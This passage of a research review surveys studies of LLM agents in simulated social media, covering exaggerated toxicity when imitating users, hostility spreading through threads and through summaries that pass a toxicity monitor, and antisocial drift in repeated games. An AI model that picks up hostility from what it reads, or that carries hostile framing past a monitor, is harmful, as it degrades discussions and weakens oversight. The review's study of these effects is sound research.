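- The first gives only the user's political leaning, as a number from −1 (left) to 1 (right) with a short explanation.
- The second leaves out the number and gives the user's account names, bio and 30 past tweets, which it says demonstrate the user's personality, tone and style.

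Both prompts then ask for a reply of at most 100 characters that fits the profile. Neither mentions toxicity.

About 5% of the human replies scored above 0.6 for toxicity on Perspective. All six models were rarely toxic when given only a political leaning. Toxic replies became more common when the models were given past tweets, and Google's models exceeded the human rate.

An overall rate can hide large errors. Agents could match the human 5% exactly while those playing gentle users were too rude and those playing rude users too gentle. Nudo and colleagues therefore compare each reply with the 30 tweets in its own prompt. If the reply has toxicity score t and the tweets have scores r₁ to r₃₀, its percentile rank is

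P(t) = (1/30) × (the number of tweets with rⱼ ≤ t).

If 27 of a user's 30 tweets score 0.3 or less, a reply that scores 0.3 is at the 90th percentile for that user. The same reply might be at the 40th percentile for a ruder user.

If an agent's replies were just like further tweets from the same user, their toxicity ranks would be spread about evenly across all percentiles, with their centre at the 50th, and only about one reply in 31 would be more toxic than all 30 of the user's sampled tweets. In most cases the models' ranks centred above the 50th percentile, and the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models were shifted furthest towards the top. Google's models were closer to an even spread but had a sharp spike at the 100th percentile, which means that many of their replies were at least as toxic as anything the user had written in the sample. The spike was larger for the smaller Google model,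 so the finding that larger models exaggerate more fits two of the three families.

The ranks don't show how large a difference is. If all of a user's tweets score below 0.05, an agent's reply that scores 0.08 reaches the 100th percentile, though hardly anyone would find it rude. People may also be harsher when they reply to a provocative political tweet than in their other tweets. Their real replies would then rank above the 50th percentile too. Nudo and colleagues had those replies and could have ranked them against the same 30 tweets, but they report ranks only for the agents. Some of the apparent exaggeration may therefore be an ordinary difference between replying and posting.

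Other measures also suggest that the agents were caricatures. When DeepSeek played Republican users, the share of its replies that were clearly pro-Republican rose from about 45% with the first prompt to 95% with the second. For neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's tweets as in human ones. In one thread, someone scolded people who refused to vote for Biden, and the real user replied by warning against voting for him. The agent playing that user took the same side in the same angry tone, calling Biden a menace, but it began with "Exactly!", as if it agreed with the tweet it was answering.

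Nudo and colleagues suggest that training makes models overuse slogans and partisan labels because such words predict the surrounding text well, but they don't test this with an experiment. They also argue that prompt design isn't the cause, but they tried only one wording for the prompt with past tweets, and it presents the tweets as a guide to tone. The two prompts differ in several ways, so the bio or the account names could also have contributed. A direct test would be to replace the toxic tweets in each sample with civil ones by the same user and run the agents again.

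The prompt contains no instruction to insult anyone, so this toxicity is hard to call instructed, although telling a model to write like a rude person comes close. The toxicity didn't emerge from interaction among the agents either, because each agent wrote single replies to human tweets and read nothing by the others.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, also found that models imitate users better when given examples of their writing than when given descriptions of them. They used nine open models to generate replies in the style of real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained a classifier to tell these replies from human ones. Adding a description of the user made almost no difference to the classifier's accuracy. Adding ten of the user's earlier replies lowered it by 2 to 6 percentage points,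 and adding relevant older posts lowered it by a further 2 to 10. Even then, the toxicity score remained one of the more useful features for identifying artificial replies. Pagan and colleagues report only how useful the score was to the classifier, so their results show that model and human replies differed in toxicity but not which were more toxic.

### Agents that don't fight back

Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025), in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, found that agents mostly don't become hostile when someone else insults them. Hostile tweets in an agent's own history may have more effect.

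Agents built on six aligned open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, held discussions that opened with real comments from human arguments that had escalated. Every participant had a persona based on US census data and a 30% chance of being a troll, with instructions to provoke the others. The other participants didn't know who the trolls were. For each turn, the program had a 40% chance of choosing the second-to-last speaker, so that two agents could argue back and forth, and otherwise picked someone at random. Each agent saw the last three comments.

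A simple instruction was enough to make the trolls toxic. The interesting question was how the others would respond, and Tsirmpas and colleagues tested this with two sets of instructions:

- With basic instructions to behave like a human user, the other participants stayed civil, and their average toxicity did not rise with the number of trolls.
- With instructions to respond to toxic comments, their toxicity was higher even in discussions without any trolls, and it rose further with each additional troll.

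The second result includes both instructed toxicity and something like contagion. The instruction caused the increase seen without trolls. The further increase as trolls were added depended on what the agents read, but it occurred only when the prompt told them to react. Because Tsirmpas and colleagues varied the instruction and the number of hostile agents separately, their result is clearer evidence than COSMOS provides that an instruction can enable contagion.

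When Tsirmpas and colleagues let agents choose whether to reply or stay silent, the agents replied 97% of the time. The civil agents nearly always answered the trolls, and did so politely, whereas real users can ignore an insult.

Tsirmpas and colleagues think the likely cause is safety training, which discourages models from engaging with toxic content. The moderator may also have helped keep the agents calm. Judging by the length of the discussions, an agent acting as moderator seems to have had a turn after every comment in these tests, and moderators spoke at almost every opportunity. Participants could see only three comments at a time, so one answering a troll would usually have seen at least one calm message from the moderator. In the main experiments, participants' average toxicity was 0.18 without a moderator, and adding one lowered it by 0.03 to 0.04, depending on the moderator's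 instructions. This effect is probably too small to explain why the agents ignored the trolls entirely, but a test without a moderator would have removed it.

Only the smaller Llama model clearly became more toxic as discussions went on, even with trolls present and instructions to react. Across all six models, toxicity in unmoderated discussions rose by about 0.001 per comment, which is negligible over 15 comments. Fidone and colleagues and Tomašević and colleagues built their forums on uncensored models, although Tsirmpas and colleagues say they had to rely on prompts because no instruction-following model exists without safety training. Running the troll experiment on an uncensored model would show how much of the restraint depends on refusals.

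These polite agents seem to conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose tuned models often continued toxic text with more toxic text. The difference may depend on whose text it was. Zhang's models had to finish a passage that was already abusive, so the natural continuation was in the same voice. The agents of Nudo and colleagues saw tweets that the prompt presented as their own. A troll's comment comes from someone else, so a well-behaved character can plausibly answer it politely. No study here varied the supposed author of the same toxic text, though such an experiment would be easy to run.

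### Does the choice of model explain spontaneous toxicity?

Some researchers describe agents that become toxic without being told to. Nudo and colleagues call the heightened toxicity of their agents "unprompted", Fidone and colleagues call theirs emergent, and there are reports of agents on live platforms being toxic when their prompts did not request it. Tsirmpas and colleagues seem to contradict these accounts, since their agents stayed polite while trolls abused them.

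The choice of model explains some of the difference in toxicity. Base models produce toxic text from ordinary prompts far more often than tuned ones, and Grok-2 and GPT-4o portrayed bullies very differently when given the same instructions. Tsirmpas and colleagues add that an early simulation of Reddit could get toxic text even from a commercial model, because safety training was weaker then. A report of spontaneous toxicity from an old or untuned model is therefore weak evidence about current aligned models.

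But the model can't be the whole explanation. In COSMOS, the uncensored model was polite when its prompt didn't mention toxicity, and Google's aligned models were toxic when they had a user's tweets to imitate. In both cases, changing the prompt changed the behaviour of the same model. Tomašević and colleagues found that opening posts in their simulated forum were almost four times as toxic as those in the real one, and they suspect their personas and their prompts for opening posts.

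When agents are toxic without being told to be, the first thing to check is which texts the prompt presents as the agent's own. This matters especially for agents with a memory. If an agent's earlier posts appear in its later prompts, they may have the same effect as the 30 tweets in the experiment by Nudo and colleagues, and one toxic post could make another more likely. The agent might then become more toxic over time with no hostile instruction and little influence from others. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by running the same agents with and without their own past posts in the prompt.

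Most of the evidence comes from older or smaller models, some of them uncensored. GPT-4o, Grok-2, Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Gemini 2.0 are all well behind the models that companies offered in late 2026. Studies published in 2026 have the same problem. *PersonaHate*, published in November, tested Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from 2024, and *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) simulated Reddit threads with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Cost is one reason for using these models. Tsirmpas and colleagues estimate that their experiments would cost about $450 on GPT-5.1 and about $10 on small open models, and they recommend the small ones.

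*Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), which simulates how hateful posts spread, provides one of the few checks on a newer model. The researchers ran their main experiments with GPT-4o-mini and repeated them with Qwen3.5-9B. The share of agents that took a hostile stance differed by at most 0.17 percentage points between the two models, and neither produced any hostile agents when the content was harmless. This suggests that the calm default has carried over to at least one newer model. However, Qwen3.5-9B is still small, and the researchers switched off its reasoning mode to make the comparison fair. None of these studies tested whether the leading models of late 2026 would also ignore a troll, or would exaggerate a rude user's tweets as the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models did.

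## Experiments that change what agents are exposed to

Fidone and colleagues varied the moderation in their COSMOS runs, not the texts that agents read, so they could not determine the size of any contagion. Other researchers have changed the texts directly. Some make one agent hostile and measure how the others respond, while others change the feed or the platform's rules. Deciding what each agent reads gives them an advantage over researchers who observe a live platform of agents such as Chirper.ai. However, many of them measure polarisation, attention or the time agents take to agree, rather than toxicity.

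### A hostile first reply

*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* reports the most direct test of contagion. The researchers simulated matched pairs of Reddit threads, starting each thread with a real r/politics post that scored no higher than 0.5 on the toxicity classifier Detoxify. One agent, the focal agent, wrote the first reply. Its prompt told it to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other. The remaining agents' prompt cast them as engaged users and didn't encourage toxicity. That prompt, the opening post, the shape of the thread, the order of speakers and the random seed were the same in both runs.

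The outcome is the average toxicity score μ of all replies that the focal agent did not write. For each opening post *s*, the effect is

Δμ(s) = μ(hostile run) − μ(constructive run).

The comparison must exclude the focal agent's own replies, because that agent is instructed to be toxic and its replies would produce a difference even if no other agent reacted.

The researchers ran 200 pairs in each of seven conditions, all with the aligned model GPT-4o-mini. The threads had four shapes. A chain has four messages, each answering the one before. A tree has three levels, with three replies to each message. A linked tree adds connections between neighbouring branches, and a wide tree has two levels, with five replies to each message. In some conditions, the focal agent replied several times.

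| Thread | Focal agent's replies | Rise in others' average toxicity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | One | 0.268 | 0.207 to 0.279 |
| Tree | One | 0.107 | 0.013 to 0.220 |
| Tree | Several | 0.225 | 0.087 to 0.388 |
| Linked tree | One | 0.034 | 0.007 to 0.043 |
| Linked tree | Several | 0.155 | 0.043 to 0.294 |
| Wide tree | One | 0.025 | 0.006 to 0.106 |
| Wide tree | Several | 0.060 | 0.020 to 0.103 |

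When the focal agent was constructive, the other agents' average toxicity was about 0.001 in every condition, so nearly all of their toxicity depended on the hostile replies. A single hostile reply had the largest effect in the chain, where it makes up much of what the next agents read. It makes up a smaller share in a tree of about 40 messages. The intervals for the different trees overlap, so the evidence that hostility spread is much stronger than the evidence about which kind of tree spread it most.

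Toxicity was spread unevenly through the chain. The most toxic 5% of replies scored 0.93 or higher, and the researchers say harmless replies diluted the toxic ones.

The hostile first reply was instructed, but the toxicity it set off in later agents was emergent. Their prompt didn't ask for hostility, and the hostility nearly disappeared when the first reply was constructive. This is stronger evidence of emergent toxicity than COSMOS provides, because the prompt in COSMOS mentioned toxic language.

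It also seems to contradict Tsirmpas and colleagues, whose agents stayed civil while trolls provoked them. One possible reason is that the moderator calmed those discussions, whereas the second agent in a chain sees little except the opening post and the hostile reply. The models also differed, since Tsirmpas and colleagues tested only open ones. Adding a moderator to half of the matched threads would show whether a moderator is enough to stop hostility from spreading.

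The experiment compares hostile first replies with constructive ones, not ordinary ones, and a constructive reply might itself calm a thread. This probably matters little with GPT-4o-mini, because the model is so rarely toxic by default. Detoxify could also give a high score to a reply that quotes an insult to object to it, and no human judges checked the scores. Such errors can't account for all the measured toxicity, because the examples in the paper include plainly hostile replies. All the opening posts were political, so the experiment doesn't test whether hostility would spread as easily under posts on other topics, such as cooking.

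### Transcript, memory and tone

The researchers describe three ways in which the hostile reply can influence later agents. It stays in the visible transcript, so agents read it directly. It can also affect a summary of the discussion that agents keep in memory. Finally, the model tends to match the tone of whatever it reads. Tone-matching is better understood as the reason the first two work, because a transcript full of insults would have no effect on a model that always answered calmly.

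To separate the transcript from memory, the researchers varied what agents could see in the four-message chain:

| What each agent reads | Average rise in toxicity | Toxicity of the last reply in hostile runs |
|---|---|---|
| The whole thread | 0.268 | 0.143 |
| Only the message it answers | 0.166 | 0.017 |
| The message it answers and a summary | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| Only a summary | 0.012 | 0.033 |

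The transcript had the larger effect on average toxicity. When agents read only the message they were answering, the quarrel had almost ended by the last reply (last column). When they also read a summary, average toxicity was about the same, but the last reply was more than eight times as toxic. The earlier replies must have been milder, so the summary seems to have prolonged the hostility without adding to the total. These two conditions differ only in the summary, which makes them the cleanest comparison for memory, although the researchers give no margin of error for the last replies.

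Even when agents could see the whole thread, the last reply was less toxic than the average. A single hostile reply started a quarrel that faded over a few messages. The replies in these chains did not get steadily harsher, though four messages may be too few for such a spiral to develop.

The paper concentrates on what it calls memory laundering. After each message, the model updates a running summary of fewer than 80 words. A summary might record that a discussion "has become heated". That phrase contains no insult and gets a low toxicity score, but the next agent still learns from it that the discussion is hostile. The model is instructed to summarise the discussion's "key points and tone", so it makes sense that some of the tone survives.

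To measure this hidden influence, the researchers define the sub-threshold propagation gap. If *M* is the summary, *v* is the next reply and τ is the toxicity threshold, then

SPG(τ) = E[tox(v) | tox(M) < τ, hostile run] − E[tox(v) | tox(M) < τ, constructive run].

The gap is the difference between hostile and constructive runs in the average toxicity of the next reply, counting only cases where a monitor would have passed the summary as safe. At a threshold of 0.5, every summary in the chain passed. The replies that followed averaged 0.141 in the hostile runs and 0.001 in the constructive ones, a gap of 0.140. In a tree, the gap was 0.049.

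The gap of 0.140 can't be due to the summaries alone, because those agents also read the message they were answering, which was often toxic itself. When agents read only a summary, the gap was 0.097, which is hard to reconcile with an average rise of only 0.012 in the same condition. If every summary is below the threshold, the two measures should average nearly the same replies, and the paper doesn't explain why they differ eightfold. The most toxic 5% of replies in this condition scored at least 0.68, which puts the overall average at 0.034 or higher. The figure of 0.012 must therefore be too low, unless the constructive runs were unusually toxic. Summaries probably pass on some hostility by themselves, but these numbers fit an effect anywhere from a small fraction of the transcript's to more than half of it.

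These memories summarise a shared discussion, so they don't show whether an agent that rereads its own earlier insults becomes more likely to write new ones, as Nudo and colleagues' experiment with users' past tweets might suggest.

### What reduced the spread

The researchers compared remedies on Llama 3.1 8B because one remedy involved retraining the model, and its weights are open. For the retraining, they used direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to make a model more likely to produce the preferred one. Each pair contained a reply from a constructive run and the matching, more toxic reply from the hostile run. They trained the model to prefer the civil reply even when the thread above it was hostile.

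| Remedy | Average rise in toxicity | Top 5% of replies score at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.90 |
| Replace toxic messages with a placeholder | 0.061 | 0.65 |
| Retrain the model | 0.061 | 0.78 |
| Rewrite toxic summaries | 0.081 | 0.76 |
| Rewrite toxic messages | 0.031 | 0.17 |
| Rewrite both | 0.011 | 0.14 |
| Rewrite both and retrain | 0.006 | 0.10 |

Retraining roughly halved the effect, whether used alone or with another remedy. With messages already rewritten, for example, retraining lowered the rise from 0.031 to 0.016. One would expect this if tone-matching multiplies the hostility that comes in through the transcript and the summary.

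The most effective single remedy was to have the program rewrite toxic messages before any other agent read them. This removes the exposure, so the result supports the conclusion that exposure causes the toxicity. It provides little evidence about how to calm agents that have already read something hostile.

The paper's main practical advice is to clean messages before summarising them, since a finished summary may look harmless while still carrying the hostile framing. With GPT-4o-mini, rewriting finished summaries left a gap of 0.086, while cleaning messages before storing them reduced it to less than 0.001. The advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Another remedy kept toxic messages out of the summary. According to the paper's formula, it also acts before the summary is written, yet it left a gap of 0.103. Under that remedy, the next agent could still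 read the toxic message itself, which may matter more than when the cleaning happens.

The effect of rewriting summaries is also puzzling, because the program rewrites only summaries that score above 0.5, and none did in the untreated GPT-4o-mini runs. It should have had almost nothing to rewrite, but the average rise in toxicity still fell from 0.168 to 0.024. The memory experiments need replication before anyone relies on their exact figures. The effect of the transcript is more certain, because it doesn't depend on summaries and appeared in all seven conditions.

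Contagion is also likely to vary by model. Without any remedy, the average rise was 0.130 for Llama and 0.168 for GPT-4o-mini in a similar setting. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a larger difference in a simulated crowd, where alarm spread from an initial frightened agent. The alarm died out with one model that read others' emotional cues correctly but responded little to differences in personality. That study tracked emotional states rather than toxic text.

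### Antisocial drift in repeated games

Agents can also change after interacting with others who never insult them. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents play games in which each player can cooperate or defect. They measured the agents' answers to personality questionnaires, not toxic language.

The three games were the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt, which have different payoffs. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each game lasted five rounds, and each round had a short chat followed by a decision. Before and after the game, the agents answered yes-or-no questions about twelve traits, such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism (a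 willingness to manipulate others). An agent's score for a trait is the share of its answers that match that trait.

Chang and colleagues tracked agents whose default prompt described them as competitive game players. In the uniform setting, all three players had this prompt. In the mixed setting, one opponent had instructions to be benevolent and the other had instructions to win by any means, including lying. The researchers also tried two remedies in the mixed setting: repeating the agent's prompt before every response, and adding reminders of traits it had shown before the game. The table gives the change in Machiavellianism in percentage points.

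| Model | Uniform | Mixed | Mixed, prompt repeated | Mixed, with trait reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

Two models became more antisocial, and they changed more with a malicious opponent. For Llama, the average increase across four antisocial traits was about 25 points larger in the mixed setting than in the uniform one. Qwen became less antisocial when nobody intervened, and gpt-oss-120b hardly changed. The claim that models drift towards antisocial conduct therefore fits only half of the models tested.

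DeepSeek drifted even when no player had malicious instructions, so the game itself seems to contribute to the change, in addition to contagion from a malicious player. Some of the games reward defection, and in one version of the prisoner's dilemma the prompt warned that the lowest-scoring player would be shut down. The difference between the uniform and mixed settings is a better guide to the other players' effect than the total drift, although the mixed setting also added a benevolent player.

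Repeating the prompt made matters worse. Chang and colleagues suggest that models pay less attention to their initial prompt as a conversation grows, but that repeating it doesn't help because it doesn't mention the model's cooperative tendencies. A simpler explanation is that the repeated text begins by calling the agent "a competitive game player", and the model acts accordingly. The trait reminders worked much better, at least on the questionnaire. But their statements came from the same collection as the test questions, so some of the improvement may only show that models answer consistently with a statement they have just read.

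The agents also answered the final questionnaire with the game still in their context, so they may have treated the questions as part of the competition, where ruthlessness is a reasonable strategy. For the study of toxicity, the results mainly suggest that the same exposure can change one model and barely affect another. It is not yet known whether an agent that agrees with more Machiavellian statements also writes more insults.

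### Debates with one hostile speaker

Two studies put a hostile agent into a debate and measured how the debate ended. Mangold (2025), in *The High Cost of Incivility*, gave two agents opposite sides of a controversial question, drawn from 64 that included gun control and a ban on beauty contests. In some debates, Mangold told one agent to be mildly or moderately toxic, which ranged from sarcasm and smugness to dismissing the other's arguments as idiotic. The debate ended when either agent wrote "convinced" or a moderator, also a language model, decided that they agreed.

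Civil debates took an average of 9.4 arguments, compared with 11.3 (20% more) with a mildly toxic agent and about 11.8 (25% more) with a moderately toxic one. Mangold also tested heavy toxicity, with open insults and contempt, but the model refused so often that too few debates were left to analyse.

*Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026) repeated the experiment with two smaller models, which did produce heavily toxic debates. Heavy toxicity lengthened debates by 74% for GPT-OSS 120B and by 143% for Mistral 24B. The toxic agent's win rate ranged from about 60% for the original Llama model to about 75% for Mistral. Speaking first also helped, with win rates between 58% and 69%.

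Neither study shows contagion, because neither reports the toxicity of the other debater. The hostile agent is toxic because it was told to be, and a debate can take longer for reasons unrelated to the opponent's tone. An agent told to show contempt for its opponent's arguments is probably less willing to write "convinced", which would both lengthen the debate and raise its win rate. Mangold's reading of the debates suggests that the other agents restated their arguments, cleared up misunderstandings and tried to calm things down. This resembles the behaviour of the patient agents of Tsirmpas and colleagues more than the quarrels in the simulated Reddit threads.

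The existing transcripts could be used to test properly for contagion. A researcher would score only the messages of the agent with neutral instructions, then compare debates in which its opponent was toxic with debates on the same question in which both sides were civil. If the neutral agent was more toxic when its opponent was toxic, that would be evidence of contagion.

### Feeds and platform rules

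On a real platform, an algorithm chooses much of what people read. Researchers can change the algorithm in a simulation and compare the results, but most who have done this measured outcomes other than toxicity.

An early exception is Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*. They created 500 agents with personas from a survey of US voters and ran them on GPT-3.5, a model that is now several generations old. The agents shared news stories from 1 July 2020, then liked and commented on each other's posts for roughly one simulated day. The same agents used three platforms with different feeds:

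- The first showed popular posts from accounts that the agent followed, which mostly had similar politics.
- The second showed popular posts from everyone.
- The third used a "bridging" algorithm, which ranked a post by its likes from members of the party opposed to its author's.

The researchers measured toxicity as an outcome, using the average score from Perspective API. They also measured interaction between parties with the E–I index, (E − I)/(E + I), where E is the number of interactions across party lines and I is the number within a party. The index runs from −1, when all interactions are within parties, to 1, when all are between them.

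| Feed | Average toxicity | E–I index for comments |
|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Everyone | 0.13 | −0.70 |
| Bridging | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The second feed was the most toxic. Törnberg and colleagues say that agents responded to provocative posts from the other side, which made those posts more popular and therefore more visible. The bridging feed had far more contact across party lines and the least toxicity. On this evidence, exposure to political opponents isn't enough to make agents hostile, and which of the opponents' posts they see also matters.

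The study can't show why the bridging feed was calmer. The algorithm favoured posts that both parties liked, such as one about LGBTQ representation in country music, so the posts it showed differed in subject and tone as well as in their authors' politics. The agents may have behaved the same way but had less to argue about. Törnberg and colleagues also describe the scores as those of the resulting timeline. If they scored only the posts that the feed displayed, a feed could look calmer because it hid toxic posts, even if agents wrote just as many. They report one figure per platform with no margin of error, so the gap of 0.02 between the first and third feeds could be chance.

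Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested six changes to a similar platform with 500 agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. They measured how far agents followed members of their own party, how unequally attention was distributed, and whether strong partisans attracted more followers and reposts, but they did not measure toxicity. The agents could post, repost and follow but not comment, so they could not argue in threads.

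On the unmodified platform, agents overwhelmingly followed their own side, with an average E–I index of −0.84. The most popular 10% of agents had about 75% to 80% of all followers. Partisanship correlated only weakly with follower count (0.11).

The six changes had mixed effects:

- A chronological feed for posts from unfollowed accounts made attention much more equal, but strengthened the link between partisanship and popularity.
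- Giving less prominence to widely reposted content reduced inequality by a smaller amount.
- Showing more posts from the other party changed little, because agents still engaged mostly with their own side.
- Favouring posts with signs of empathy and reasoning weakened the advantage of partisans, but concentrated attention on fewer posts.
- Hiding the numbers of followers and reposts had little effect on the network, as did hiding users' biographies.

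The empathy-based ranking also raised the average E–I index to −0.74, but one of the five runs of the unmodified platform had the same value by chance, so an improvement this size isn't very convincing with five runs per condition. Larooij and Törnberg call this ranking a bridging algorithm too, but it selects posts by their wording, not by likes from the other party. Their experiment therefore doesn't test whether the calmer conversations from 2023 would recur. A replication would need a toxicity score for what agents write and agents that can reply to each other.

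The most recent of these studies tested changes to the amount, position and apparent source of news. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, generated 13,835 agents and showed each one 20 feeds of 40 real posts from X. They counted how often agents liked, commented on or reposted news, or followed a news account. They did not measure toxicity or polarisation as outcomes.

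Agents with an ordinary feed engaged with news 0.027 times per feed. Adding two news posts raised this rate to 0.23, and adding four raised it to 0.36. Attributing two added posts to celebrities gave a rate of 0.35. Placing two added posts near the top of the feed had the largest effect, raising the rate to 1.62.

Much of that last effect may come from language models' tendency to respond unevenly to different parts of a long text. The agents received all 40 posts in one prompt, whereas a person scrolls through a feed. In the ordinary feed, the first three posts received 70% of all engagement, and a post in first place got the same response whether or not it was news. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of the effect. A toxicity experiment that moved hostile posts to the top of a feed would have the same problem, since agents might react more because of where the posts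 appeared in the prompt. Shuffling the prompt while keeping the displayed ranks fixed would help to separate the effects of prompt position and rank.

Li and colleagues could compare their result for the amount of news with a human study, in which changing YouTube's recommendations increased the news share of what people watched by 1.36 percentage points for every point added to the news share of their recommendations. The corresponding figures for the agents were 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four. The match is encouraging, although watching a video differs from liking a post, and it does not show whether agents react to insults as people do. The feeds contained randomly selected human posts and not the agents' own comments, so hostility could not have spread from agent to agent in this design.

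Feeds can also change how agents write. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) compared matched runs and found that a feed ranked by other agents' votes made final posts more similar in wording. It measured wording and opinions, not toxicity, but agents might well pick up insults from each other in the same way. The paper also warns against treating every generated post as an independent sample. Posts from one run share a history, so a chance event early on can affect all of them.

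This makes repeated runs important. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) used Y Social to vary the recommender for 1,000 agents while keeping other settings fixed, with ten runs for each version. It measured how visible posts and their authors were. Running a toxicity classifier over the texts from such an experiment would take little extra work and would improve on the single figures from 2023. Comparing the toxicity of everything the agents wrote with that of everything the feed displayed would also show whether an algorithm had made agents more civil or had only hidden the worst of what they wrote.

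## Simulated communities compared with real ones

Matched runs can show what makes agents more or less toxic, but researchers need human data to tell whether the agents behave like people. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) argue in *Don’t Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* that researchers should check a simulation against such data before running it, and report how closely it matches beside every finding. Few researchers do this. Tomašević and colleagues cite a review which found that most studies judge only whether the output seems believable, and that nearly all report a single run.

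### A technology forum on Voat

Voat was a Reddit-like site, now defunct, with many far-right users. Tomašević and colleagues ran 30 simulations of its technology forum, each covering 30 days and using a different random seed, and compared them with 30 separate 30-day periods of the real forum. Using many real periods matters as much as repeating the simulation, because it shows how much the real forum varied over time.

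The researchers set the size, turnover and activity of the population from a different sample of the forum's history. They gave the agents personas from four right-of-centre political groups and a list of 1,000 links from the real forum. They scored toxicity with a classifier trained on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements for detecting veiled hate speech. The classifier's scores aren't comparable with Perspective's.

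| Measure (99% confidence interval) | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 593 (577 to 610) | 569 (495 to 642) |
| Comments | 904 (880 to 927) | 733 (601 to 865) |
| Users | 610 (595 to 625) | 591 (505 to 677) |
| Average toxicity, all texts | 0.143 (0.135 to 0.151) | 0.119 (0.108 to 0.129) |
| Average toxicity, opening posts | 0.116 (0.107 to 0.124) | 0.031 (0.027 to 0.035) |
| Average toxicity, comments | 0.161 (0.151 to 0.170) | 0.189 (0.173 to 0.205) |

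The simulation was slightly more toxic than Voat overall, but only because of its opening posts, which were about 3.8 times as toxic as real ones. Simulated comments were about 15% less toxic than real comments, which partly offset the difference. If the opening posts had been as mild as Voat's and nothing else had changed, the simulation's average toxicity would have been about 0.11, below the real figure.

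Tomašević and colleagues suspect that the supplied links, as well as the personas and prompts, encouraged confrontational opening posts. The way agents share links may also contribute. An agent reads the article and writes a commentary, which becomes the opening post. Many opening posts on a real link-sharing forum are probably little more than a headline, so the study may partly be comparing commentary with headlines.

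### The assigned toxicity levels and the neutral personas

The toxicity levels written into the personas had the intended effect. In all 30 runs, agents assigned "moderately" toxic personas had the highest average toxicity, and those assigned "absolutely no" toxicity had the lowest. Tomašević and colleagues therefore "do not claim that toxicity emerges from platform dynamics" and attribute it to the levels in the personas and to the uncensored model.

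About 12.6% of simulated texts scored above 0.5 for toxicity, but only 5% of agents were assigned the "moderately" toxic level. Unless those agents were much more active than the rest, more than half of the toxic texts came from agents whose personas included an instruction not to be toxic. The classifier may explain some of this, since a populist complaint about diversity could score highly without containing an insult. Other parts of the personas could also have contributed.

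Giving the agents neutral personas reduced average toxicity by 46.7% and the share of texts with a toxicity score above 0.5 by 51.5%. Removing only the agents' politics made much less difference. Changing the randomness of the model's wording, the turnover of agents or the amount of activity had no clear effect on average toxicity.

The 46.7% figure comes from a separate, much smaller simulation that ran for 10 days with about five active agents a day instead of 37. Its average toxicity with ordinary personas was 0.459, more than three times the 0.143 of the main simulation. A 46.7% cut lowers that to about 0.245, so the small simulation with neutral personas was still more toxic than the main one with ordinary personas. Tomašević and colleagues don't explain why the small simulation was so toxic. Their test is good evidence that personas affect toxicity, but it doesn't show that neutral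 personas would halve toxicity in the main simulation. It also doesn't separate the effect of the assigned toxicity level from that of the other cues in the persona.

### Testing for escalation within threads

In the simulated forum, texts deeper in a thread tended to be more toxic, with a rank correlation of 0.122 between depth and toxicity. Every thread begins with an opening post, and opening posts were milder than comments. That difference alone produces a positive correlation, so the result does not by itself show that arguments became more toxic as they went on.

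A shuffling test can separate the two explanations:

1. Keep the opening posts at the top and randomly reassign the depths of the comments.
2. Calculate the correlation between depth and toxicity again.
3. Repeat this many times to find the range of correlations that would occur if a comment's depth made no difference.

The correlation in the original order was 0.122, within the range of 0.121 to 0.127 that contained 95% of the shuffled correlations (p = 0.896). If threads escalated, it would have been higher than most of the shuffled values. The difference between posts and comments explains the whole correlation.

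A correlation between thread depth and toxicity is easily mistaken for evidence that populations of agents drift towards hostility, which weakens the claim that they do. A rise in average toxicity over a whole run can be misread in the same way. Activity in the simulated forum grew during the 30 days. If comments are more toxic than posts and increase faster, average toxicity will rise even though neither has become more toxic. A claim of drift should therefore hold for posts and comments separately.

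The test can't rule out drift in general. The average thread had only 2.5 texts, including the opening post, so most conversations had little room to escalate. Tomašević and colleagues say that tone could not accumulate among agents without long-term memory. The test also doesn't measure contagion, because if toxic posts drew toxic comments and mild posts drew mild ones, hostility would be spreading from text to text without increasing with depth.

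Still, the result is consistent with the discussions in Tsirmpas and colleagues' study and with the simulated Reddit threads, where toxicity hardly rose or soon faded. None of these studies gave agents a memory of their own past quarrels, so whether such memories would make toxicity drift over time remains untested.

### The 2022 Italian election

Composta and colleagues based their agents more closely on real people in *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (ICWSM 2026). They took each agent's political coalition, level of activity and average toxicity from a collection of about 19 million tweets from the 2022 Italian general election. They ran 100 agents on Y Social for 21 simulated days. The agents discussed civil rights, immigration, nuclear energy and the *reddito di cittadinanza*, a benefit for people in poverty.

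The researchers varied three things:

- The model was an uncensored version of Llama with either 3 billion or 70 billion parameters.
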